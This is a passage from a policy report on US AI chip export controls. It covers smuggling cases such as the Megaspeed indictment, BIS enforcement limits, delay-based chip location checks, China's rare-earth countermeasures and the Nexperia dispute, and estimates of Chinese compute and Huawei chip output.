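The House Homeland Security Committee recommends both building an American open-weight alternative and penalizing illicit extraction. An American open model good enough to replace Kimi K3 would give Chinese developers, free and legally, many of the abilities they allegedly used false accounts to extract. A company could limit the loss by releasing only models a step behind its best closed ones, but they would still have to be better than the Chinese open models. As long as those trail the American frontier by only months, almost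 any model good enough to win users back will be one its developer could still have sold.

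## Smuggling, inspection and chip location checks

A developer can give a model away by uploading a file, but a smuggler has to get chips into a building in China. Someone must order them, pay for them, ship them and plug them in. Companies and officials have several chances to stop this, and each can fail:

| Step | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the customer | Chipmaker, server maker or reseller | The real buyer hides behind another company, or the seller looks away |
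| Licence | BIS | The application gives false details, or the first destination needs no licence |
| Inspection after delivery | BIS officers abroad | There are few officers, and a visit covers a single day |
| Investigation | BIS agents, the FBI and prosecutors | Witnesses and records are in other countries |
| Penalty | BIS or a court | The offender is out of reach, or the profit outweighs the risk |

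The first step is important because companies see every order and BIS does not. Until November 2026, for example, an independent company in Singapore could buy H100s without a licence, so BIS had no application to review. Ansari points out that the chip controls rely on someone being able to verify how a buyer uses the goods and detect diversion through third countries, but don't provide a way to do either.

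### A small agency with a large territory

Congress gave BIS about $191 million for fiscal year 2025 and $235 million for 2026. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, spent about twenty times the 2026 amount on Nvidia servers that it rented to Chinese customers. In the mid-2020s BIS had between 500 and 600 staff, who wrote the rules, handled nearly 40,000 licence applications a year and investigated violations. About a dozen of its officers worked abroad. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) reported in 2025 that just one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

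These officers carry out end-use checks, visiting a buyer to see whether the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. BIS completed about 1,500 checks worldwide in fiscal year 2023, or roughly one for every 25 licence applications. The checks covered all dual-use goods, including machine tools and aircraft parts, so only some concerned chips. In China, BIS needs the Commerce Ministry's cooperation to visit. Since October 2022, it has pressured Beijing by restricting Chinese buyers when the ministry delays a check for more than 60 days.

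The November 2026 rule gives BIS more applications to review, from five more countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule does not set out the evidence against each country or show how much of the problem licences would solve, compared with better enforcement of existing controls. A licence requirement makes the buyer put its claims in writing, which helps prosecutors, but it will not stop a buyer who is willing to lie about those claims unless someone checks them.

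### How many chips got through

Nobody has a count of the restricted chips in China. The available figures measure different things, so the last column below converts them into rough numbers of chips:

| Source | What it covers | Figure | Approximate chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | 140,000 (middle estimate) |
| *Financial Times* | Sales in China over three months of 2025 | more than $1 billion | 16,000 |
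| US prosecutors | One alleged scheme | about $2.5 billion | 67,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | Restricted Nvidia chips that reached China | more than 1.5 gigawatts | 1,070,000 |

CNAS based its estimate on reported smuggling deals and other public evidence, and its range is wide because few deals become public. The *Financial Times* relied on sales contracts, company filings and information from people in the trade. Its figure converts to about 16,000 chips at the price it reported, roughly half a million dollars for a server with eight of Nvidia's B200s. The prosecutors' figure comes from a single case, and converting it to chips assumes a price of $300,000 for an eight-chip server.

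AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis used its own data for the figure, but does not give a method. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and networking, 1.5 gigawatts would run nearly 1.1 million H100s. It would run around half as many B300s, which need about twice as much power each.

The SemiAnalysis figure is more than seven times the middle CNAS estimate. Part of the gap arises because CNAS covered one year and SemiAnalysis apparently gives a running total. The SemiAnalysis count of "restricted" chips could also include H800s and H20s that Nvidia sold lawfully in China before BIS restricted them, which may explain more of the gap. If it does not include them, smuggling must have grown several times over since 2024.

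Court cases give the firmest evidence but the lowest totals, which are best read as a minimum because they cover only schemes that investigators have found and think they can prove. The alleged $2.5 billion scheme alone would equal almost half the middle CNAS estimate for 2024, though not all of it took place that year. That makes the bottom of the CNAS range look too low.

### The Megaspeed case

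In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun with diverting American servers to China (US Department of Justice, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Liaw co-founded the company that made the servers, and Chang was one of its sales managers. The Associated Press identified the company as Super Micro Computer of California.

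On 8 December prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that added a Chinese executive, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and tied the scheme to Megaspeed. Associated Press' *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) calls the indictment the administration's most definitive allegation yet that Megaspeed helped smuggle Nvidia chips. The allegation is separate from Megaspeed's rental business, which was generally legal until November.

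Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for servers and used his own companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. It also reports an allegation that the group used replica servers to pass American inspections after the real ones had left for China.

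The customer check had worked at first, but compliance staff have little defence against a senior colleague who wants the sale. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which draws on the indictment and Associated Press reporting, says the server maker stopped dealing with Megaspeed around late February 2025. Prosecutors allege that Liaw then arranged for another company to order more than 1,000 servers, knowing that Megaspeed was the real buyer. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list that June.

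Here is how matters stood on 9 December:

| Person or company | Allegation | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Shao | Charged with conspiring to break export law, to smuggle and to defraud the United States | Fugitive |
| Liaw | Same charges | Pleaded not guilty and awaits trial |
| Chang | Same charges | Fugitive |
| Sun, a broker | Conspiring to break export law | Pleaded guilty in October |
| Megaspeed | Named in the indictment but not a defendant | Denies wrongdoing |
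| Super Micro | Not charged | Says the men broke its policies and that it is cooperating |
| Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang | Not charged | Huang denies knowing of any diversion |

Only Sun has admitted guilt. The plea supports the claim that someone in the group conspired to break export law, but it does not establish what Liaw knew or whether Megaspeed's managers took part. Megaspeed says it runs a lawful business and is holding an internal inquiry.

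The case became a crisis for Nvidia in November, when news outlets reported that Jensen Huang had had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former head of Megaspeed. US officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The December indictment does not name her or accuse her of wrongdoing. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that he resigned in mid-November and that the board reinstated him on 23 November, the day after President Trump publicly called for his return. Trump said the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang.

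Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026) lists several inquiries that remained open: a review by independent directors, an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission into what Nvidia told investors, and a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. The administration was investigating one of Nvidia's customers while pressing Nvidia's board over who should run the company. That overlap and the administration's 25% charge on H200 sales to China give outsiders reason to doubt that it will enforce the rules strictly against Nvidia, whatever the investigators find.

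Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or would do so. This does not rule out diversion without Nvidia's knowledge. He accepted that recent reports had raised questions about Megaspeed and promised to investigate. He had made a broader denial in May 2025, when he said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips.

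He also announced that Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board has a new committee on national security and export controls. These changes may help with customers like Megaspeed. But Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and resellers, and the servers in the indictment came from one of these companies.

Senators from both parties were unconvinced. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, asked whether companies can be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of repeatedly lying to justify his chip sales to China. On 8 December, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new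 China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week on the defence bill, including the three chip measures that the scandal had helped advance.

### What offenders have paid

Smuggling cases take years, and most of those involving AI chips are recent. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring* describes a case from March 2026 in which three people allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips in California and send them to China through Thailand. In a Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in about eight months. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison.

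Cases involving older technology show the penalties that export violations can bring. Yi-Chi Shih, an engineer in Los Angeles, received 63 months in prison in 2021 for a scheme to obtain chips with military uses for a Chinese company. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip design tools, agreed to plead guilty over at least 56 sales to a front for China's National University of Defense Technology, which had been on the Entity List since 2015. The sales brought in about $45 million, and Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million in penalties.

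Paying three times the value of the sales should deter a company that expects to be caught. BIS can generally fine an offender up to twice the value of a transaction, so a smuggler whose profit is half the value of the goods would lose money on average only if the chance of paying the maximum fine were above one in four. But a smuggler in Shenzhen with no American assets may put that chance near zero. The threat of prison, up to 20 years for a wilful violation, mainly affects people who live in the United States or travel to countries that would extradite them.

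More certain detection would therefore probably do more good than heavier fines, which is the main argument for having chips report where they are.

### Measuring distance with a delay

Suppose a data centre in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, has bought 1,000 H200s. To check one of them remotely, a trusted computer in Singapore, called a landmark, goes through these steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
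2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and uses a matching public key to confirm that this particular chip signed the number.

The number has to be new each time, or someone could record an old answer and replay it. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the message has to go there and back:

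Maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres from Singapore. The nearest sizeable Chinese city, Sanya on the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres away. The chip cannot be there, because a reply would take at least 20 milliseconds. Radio signals travel faster through air, at 300 kilometres per millisecond, but even with a radio link the chip would be at most 600 kilometres away.

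Bends in cables, delays in equipment and the time the chip takes to sign its reply all make the chip look farther away than it is, never nearer. A slow reply therefore does not prove smuggling. A delay of 30 milliseconds could come from a chip in southern China or from one in Johor on a congested network. The landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, and several landmarks can narrow the area further.

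The method is less useful near a border. A 4-millisecond reply to a landmark in Hanoi would not rule out the Chinese city of Nanning, about 300 kilometres away. It also depends on the secret key staying in the chip, because anyone who extracted the key could answer from elsewhere. Nor does the method identify the user, so a chip verified to be in Johor may still be working for a customer in Shenzhen.

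The location check could work well, though, against the fraud alleged in the Megaspeed case. A replica server has no working chip to sign the number, so it would fail the test. The test costs almost nothing to run and could cover all 1,000 chips every day, while an inspector might visit once in several years. Officials would still need a list of which chip went to which buyer, and a rule for what happens when a chip doesn't respond. The chip may have gone to China, but its owner may also have unplugged it or kept it offline for security.

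### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, one of the three measures in the defence bill, would make location checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. His original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require a software, firmware or hardware location check on advanced chips before export. Exporters would have to tell BIS promptly if they learned that a chip had moved to an unauthorised place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. The department would also study stronger security features and could later require them.

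Nvidia objects mainly on security grounds. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building kill switches and back doors into chips would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 for encrypting phone calls. The government would have held the keys. A researcher found a flaw in the chip the next year, and the project failed.

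Supporters reply, correctly, that the basic location check is neither a kill switch nor a back door. The landmark can confirm that a chip is within a certain distance, but it cannot read the chip's data or turn it off. Since the H100, Nvidia's data-centre chips have also contained keys that let customers verify the chips' identity. Reber's warning has more force against the second part of the bill, because a department allowed to add stronger features could eventually ask for remote shutdown, and a flaw in that feature could disable honest customers' data centres.

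The commercial objection to location checks is that foreign buyers will distrust chips that report to Washington. China's internet regulator cited American proposals for chip tracking when it summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025. But Beijing had other reasons to discourage purchases of American chips, and buyers elsewhere have few alternatives while Huawei's chips are scarce. An honest data centre operator in Malaysia might prefer chips that send a daily signal to a long wait for a licence. Congress could ease the licence requirement for chips that pass regular checks, which would give owners a reason to keep them connected.

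Nvidia has meanwhile moved some way towards its critics. In December 2025 it said it was developing optional software for monitoring customers' chips, including their location. A year later, Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, though he gave no figures for its use. The deployment weakens the claim that monitoring is inherently unsafe. But a voluntary tool will not find many smuggled chips, because smugglers will not install it.

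### Which other checks are feasible

A location check shows where a chip is, but not what it is doing. In April 2026 Ansari assessed 20 hardware-level mechanisms for governing AI computing, rating each from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Those for monitoring use include:

| Mechanism | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and hardware records | Deployable now | They omit private data centres and cover one company at a time |
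| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Deployable if the operator cooperates | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near term | A customer can split its work among several companies |
| Measuring a site's electricity use | Deployable for rough detection | AI training can look like a climate simulation |
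| Counters inside the chip that record its operations | Needs research | No working prototype exists |

The recognition software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests, but it would still produce many false alarms where training is rare. If 20 of a data centre's 1,000 jobs were training runs and the software misclassified 5% of each kind, it would flag 19 of the 20 but also 49 of the other 980. The software is therefore more useful for choosing which customers to ask about than for proving a violation.

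The mechanisms that are ready now mostly rely on an operator to keep honest records or let someone take measurements. They could help a Japanese cloud company comply with the November rule on Chinese customers, but the operator of a data centre full of smuggled chips would not cooperate, so the check has to be built into the chip. One design would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the processor, each of which would stop working when a licensed allowance of computing ran out. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would need little space, using the equivalent of only 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors, but they would be difficult to protect from an owner who has the chip in a laboratory and plenty of time.

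Ansari thinks complete protection is the wrong standard and proposes hardware that shows evidence of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use. This should help deter a company that wants to keep buying chips, since it could lose future supplies if an inspector found a broken seal. It would be less likely to deter a smuggler who never expects an inspection.

On-chip counters would also take years to deploy. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to get enough of the new chips into data centres. If work began at the end of 2026, enough chips would be in place between 2032 and 2034. Location checks could be introduced much sooner, because they can use keys that many chips already contain.

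## China's own export controls and their use as leverage

The machines that make AI chips and the data centres that house them depend on strong permanent magnets. The best of these contain rare earths, a group of 17 metals that are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate. According to the International Energy Agency's commentary *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025), China accounted for about 60% of the mining and 91% of the refining of magnet rare earths in 2024. It also makes 94% of the magnets. China can therefore respond to US limits on chip exports by withholding magnets.

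### The 2020 law and its lists

China passed its first general export control statute in October 2020. Under the National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), officials publish a control list and require a license to export the items on it. Exporters also need a license for unlisted goods if they know, or should know, that the export may endanger national security or help with terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. Officials can temporarily control other unlisted goods for up to two years, and Article 48 lets China retaliate against any country that abuses export controls.

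China puts foreign buyers that may endanger its security on a restricted name list. An exporter that sells to one of them without permission can be fined ten to twenty times the value of the sale, compared with about twice under American rules.

A 2024 Chinese regulation (translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University) added a watchlist for foreign buyers that do not cooperate with Chinese checks. It also forbids Chinese companies to accept a foreign government's export control inspection without the Commerce Ministry's consent, so a company that lets in BIS officers without that consent breaks Chinese law.

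The unreliable entity list, by contrast, punishes foreign companies for how they treat Chinese ones. China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) announced it in May 2019 in response to American action against Huawei, according to WilmerHale's *China's MOFCOM Promulgated the Provisions on the Unreliable Entities List* (2020). MOFCOM's *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List* (2020) allow a company to be listed for cutting off a Chinese customer in breach of "normal market transaction principles". A listed company may lose the right to trade with China, invest there or send staff. A Japanese toolmaker that stopped servicing a Chinese factory to comply with American law could in principle be listed.

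### From gallium to magnets

China had used rare earths as leverage before it had these laws. In 2010 it cut its export quotas and reportedly held up shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute. Prices soared, and China dropped the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. Since 2023 it has used licences instead, and has announced its main controls within days of American or allied measures:

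| Chinese announcement | Measure | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips | Dutch order on lithography machines, 30 June |
| 20 October 2023 | Licences for graphite, used in batteries | Revised US chip rules, 17 October |
| 3 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | New US controls on chipmaking equipment and memory, 2 December |
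| 4 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them | New US tariffs, 2 April |
| 9 October 2025 | Five more rare earths, and foreign-made goods | BIS rule on affiliates of listed companies, 30 September |

The timing is good evidence of retaliation, although officials had probably prepared some of these measures earlier and waited for an occasion to announce them.

The licensing requirement introduced in April 2025 did the most damage. Applications piled up, and in May China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week, and the IEA reports that other carmakers also cut or temporarily stopped production. Trade recovered once the ministry began granting licences, but some rare earths still cost up to six times as much in Europe as in China. A manufacturer could avoid the higher price by moving its factory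 to China, so even a control that lets goods through can shift industry towards the country that imposes it.

### The 0.1% rule

MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) claimed authority over goods that never pass through China. From 1 December 2025, foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain magnets, chipmaking materials and parts containing them if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value of the goods.

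Suppose a German company sells a $1,000 motor to France, and its magnets contain 30 grams of Chinese dysprosium, a rare earth that helps magnets withstand heat. At an assumed price of $230 a kilogram:

Chinese content = $6.90 ÷ $1,000 = 0.69%

The motor is almost seven times over the threshold, so the German company would need permission from Beijing. In a $40,000 car, the same dysprosium would make up less than 0.02% of the value, so the finished car would apparently not need permission. The calculation leaves out neodymium, the main rare earth in most of these magnets, because the notice does not list it.

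China's threshold is 0.1%, compared with 25% under the ordinary American de minimis rule. But the United States applies an even lower threshold to certain chipmaking machines bound for China, which fall under its controls if they contain a single American chip.

Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) also finds a Chinese version of the Foreign Direct Product Rule in the notice. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* explains that this rule covered listed materials that foreign companies made with Chinese rare-earth technology, even if the ore came from elsewhere. The ministry would normally have refused licences for foreign military users, companies on China's export-control lists, and subsidiaries at least 50% owned by those companies. It would have decided case by case on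 licences for goods used to make logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, advanced memory chips, or AI with potential military uses. That would have given Beijing a say over supplies to TSMC, Samsung and their equipment makers.

Each seller would also have had to tell the next buyer about the Chinese content and the licence requirement. China would have had difficulty enforcing the rule abroad, but a company that ignored it would have risked losing its supply of magnets.

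The IEA later estimated that full use of these controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including more than $1.5 trillion each in the United States and Europe. This figure is best read as a measure of exposure, because it counts the full value of everything made with the materials, and China would lose customers, export income and goodwill long before it refused every licence.

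### The suspension and its extension

President Trump responded to the October notice by threatening an extra 100% tariff. He and President Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, and China then suspended the new controls for a year, before the rule on foreign-made goods had taken effect. In return, the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended the Affiliates Rule, BIS's September rule on companies half owned by listed ones.

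The year was due to end on 10 November 2026. The day before, the ministry extended the pause by two months while the two governments negotiated a longer trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the American deadline to the same date. This is where China's measures stood in early December:

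| Measure | Position |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | in force |
| Five more rare earths, processing equipment and battery materials | on hold until 10 January 2027 |
| Rule on foreign-made goods | on hold until 10 January 2027 |
| Measures against 16 US organisations on the restricted name list and 11 on the unreliable entity list | on hold for two months from 10 November 2026 |
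| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | on hold until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use goods for the US military | in force |

Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) notes that Chinese companies must still apply for a licence to supply the 16 U.S. entities. The ban on military sales also remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The truce therefore removed the newest restrictions but left China with a working licensing system, which it can tighten by processing applications more slowly.

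Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported warm words but no settlement on AI chips or export controls. Other countries cannot rely on the truce either, since China tightened controls on dual-use goods going to Japan in January 2026, while the truce was in force.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes simple chips that carmakers use by the billion. BIS put its Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024. About 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from a chip packaging and testing plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

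The Affiliates Rule would have cut Nexperia off from American goods as well, because Wingtech owned it. According to Dutch court documents, US officials had warned in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably need to replace its Chinese chief executive to win an exemption. On 30 September, the day BIS published the rule, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself a veto over the company's decisions. An Amsterdam court then suspended the chief executive. The Dutch minister said he had acted because of bad management, not American pressure.

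On 4 October China barred Nexperia from exporting chips from its Chinese plants, and carmakers in several countries soon ran short of them. After the Trump–Xi meeting, Beijing allowed exports for civilian use and the Dutch government suspended its order. BIS had already suspended the Affiliates Rule, so all three governments had eased or suspended their measures within about seven weeks.

Nexperia did not recover so easily, because the court's measures stayed in place. Its Dutch side stopped sending silicon wafers to Dongguan, and its Chinese side found other suppliers. In September 2026 a Chinese court froze 2.1 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets, and Wingtech was seeking 8 billion yuan in damages (Yicai Global, *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia's China Assets Amid Control Battle*, 2026). Nexperia is now claiming $2 billion from its parent, Wingtech, which rejects the allegations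 (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026).

In November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to interfere, and the officials the court had put in charge began looking for investors. Wingtech says these officials proposed separating the Chinese operations, but Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials deny planning to divide the company.

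The Netherlands could take control of the company's headquarters and China could block exports from its factory, but neither government could make the two parts of the company work together. The dispute also harmed the Netherlands far more than it harmed the United States, whose rule had helped to start it.

### Keeping know-how in and American chips out

China also restricts the knowledge that others would need to replace it as a supplier. A companion notice in October 2025 covered technology for mining and refining rare earths and for making magnets. According to Mayer Brown (2025), it extended to assembling and maintaining production lines. The MATCH Act would similarly stop allied engineers from servicing machines in China. The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements* notes that even MP Materials, the main American producer, had a Chinese company's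 help developing its mine in 2017.

That notice is also on hold, but a separate catalogue of restricted technologies still applies. China added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok, and added a ban on exporting magnet-making technology in December 2023.

Beijing has meanwhile discouraged purchases of the chips that Washington is willing to sell. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop ordering a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Two months later Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use domestic AI chips. These measures guarantee customers for Huawei and weaken any American threat to stop selling, but they leave Chinese AI developers with less computing power than they could otherwise buy.

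### Power at the hub

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, introduced the concepts of chokepoint and panopticon effects and explains how states gain such power. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because each new user gains most by joining where everyone else already is. Banks, for example, send most international payment instructions through one Belgian organisation, SWIFT. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and institutions capable of using that authority.

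China already dominated the supply of rare earths in 2010 but lacked good institutions for using that position as leverage. An export quota raises prices for every foreign buyer, whereas licensing lets the government supply a German carmaker while refusing an American missile factory. Licence applicants must also document who will use the goods and how, which tells the commerce ministry which foreign products depend on Chinese materials.

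The theory also implies that using a hub as leverage drives others to build around it. After 2010, Japan cut its total demand for rare earths by 30%, and some carmakers switched to motors without them. But *Rare earth export restrictions, price spikes and the risks of demand destruction* (2025) reports that rare-earth motors had regained their market share by 2018, after prices fell. Building around a hub is expensive, and companies lose interest when the danger seems to have passed.

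Governments are now trying to encourage investment in rare earth production outside China. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. The IEA estimates that meeting demand outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, less than 1% of the value of the annual production at risk. Yet existing plants and planned expansions would meet under a fifth of the demand for magnets outside China in 2035. New mines take about eight years on average, so China will probably keep much of this leverage into the 2030s.

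Magnets also give faster leverage than chips. A delivered H200 keeps working, but a car factory uses up its magnets and can close within weeks if supplies stop. Stockpiles would reduce that advantage cheaply. The IEA puts the net operating cost of a one-year reserve for all countries outside China at around $200 million.

### Did Beijing change American policy?

The clearest evidence that China's controls gave it leverage is the Affiliates Rule, which the United States suspended in the same deal that suspended China's October controls. Both suspensions expire on the same date. An earlier exchange also fits. After China introduced licence requirements in April 2025, Washington restricted sales of chip design software to China, then lifted the restriction in July as magnet shipments resumed. That month it also agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, which Commerce Secretary Lutnick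 said was part of the agreement on magnets.

The H200 decision of December 2025 is weaker evidence. It came soon after the truce, but Nvidia had lobbied for such sales for months, so President Trump might have allowed them anyway.

The November 2026 rule on remote access is the best evidence to the contrary. It took effect on the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen, seven weeks before the truce was due to expire. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes the new chip curbs as a test of the truce, but China's response up to early December was mild. Five days after the rule took effect, China extended the pause on its gallium ban.

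Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from three summits that year. Xi had not won much on chips either. China's controls seem to have made Washington withdraw or delay particular measures, especially new ones, without changing its aim of keeping the best chips out of China.

Congress is harder for China to bargain with than the president. Chow noted in July that lawmakers were tightening chip controls while the administration loosened some of them. A president can quickly suspend a BIS rule in return for magnets, but the limits in the December defence bill would be law, so he would have less to offer when the truce next runs out on 10 January.

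## What the controls have done to compute, models and firms

Whether chip limits are worth trading for magnets depends on what the limits have achieved. That is hard to measure because China's AI industry would have changed after the controls began in October 2022 even without them. ChatGPT appeared the next month, demand for chips soared everywhere, and Beijing was already paying for a domestic chip industry. A simple comparison of China before and after the controls can't separate their effect from these other changes.

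Each kind of evidence gets around part of the problem:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of chips and test scores of models | How far China is behind | How far behind it would be without controls |
| Comparisons of affected and unaffected companies | What a control did to the affected companies | The effect on a whole country |
| Economic models | What follows from a set of assumptions | Whether the assumptions are right |
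| Developers' own accounts | Which shortages they notice | Whether more chips would have solved them |

### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the US share of AI computing power delivered since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including chips China makes itself. The estimate dates from October 2026 and relies on customs records. An earlier count, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), gave the United States 75% and China 15%, but it covered only large computing clusters that researchers could identify, so the difference does not show that China's share fell.

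China's share is lower when measured by ownership. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that this share had been falling. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which would add about three percentage points by Epoch AI's middle estimate. Both measures leave the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad out of China's share, so they understate the computing power those companies can use.

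Chinese data centres are also smaller. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American one. This matters for training, which needs many chips in one place.

Nvidia's earlier sales to China give a rough idea of how much of the shortfall comes from the controls. Before them, Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and China provided up to a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's output in 2026 should equal about 23 million H100s, so if China still bought a quarter of it, it would receive the equivalent of 5.75 million this year. A quarter is surely too high, because American cloud companies have raised their spending so much since then, but even a tenth would be 2.3 million, more than two and a half times what Huawei will make. This calculation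 ignores Beijing's own efforts to keep Nvidia out, but it is the closest one can get to a figure for how many chips the controls have kept from China.

### Huawei's output and its memory problem

The most detailed estimates of Huawei's production come from Epoch AI, which modelled each of the company's sources of memory:

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 5.6 times |
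| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| Computing power, 2026, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

Huawei is catching up with Nvidia in the number of chips it makes, but its share of the two companies' combined computing power remains tiny because Nvidia's chips are on average nearly seven times as powerful. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) made more generous assumptions about Huawei's factories and reached similar results, putting the computing power Huawei produces at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. CFR was arguing for keeping the controls, but Epoch AI's separate model gives nearly the same figure for 2026.

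High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck, and Huawei's product range for 2026 shows how it copes:

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | a slower type, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | old Samsung stock and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory, and only 16% have high-bandwidth memory made in China. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before the United States restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the last of these to go into chips this year. Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028 if it used only Chinese memory.

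This is the best evidence that a particular control has worked. The 950PR is newer than the 910C but has half its memory bandwidth, and a company with a free choice of suppliers would be unlikely to design it that way. But US controls are not the only cause of the shortage. Memory is scarce worldwide, and Nvidia, which uses about half of the global supply, is also planning to put less of it on next year's flagship chip.

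Huawei also lost access to TSMC, its best foundry. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC in violation of the controls, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs at two dies each. Its newer chips depend much more on SMIC, China's leading foundry, and Huawei has shrunk each die by about 40%, probably because larger ones had too many defects. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Huawei had nearly matched the H200 with the 910C, but the newer 950DT has about half the computing power of an H100.

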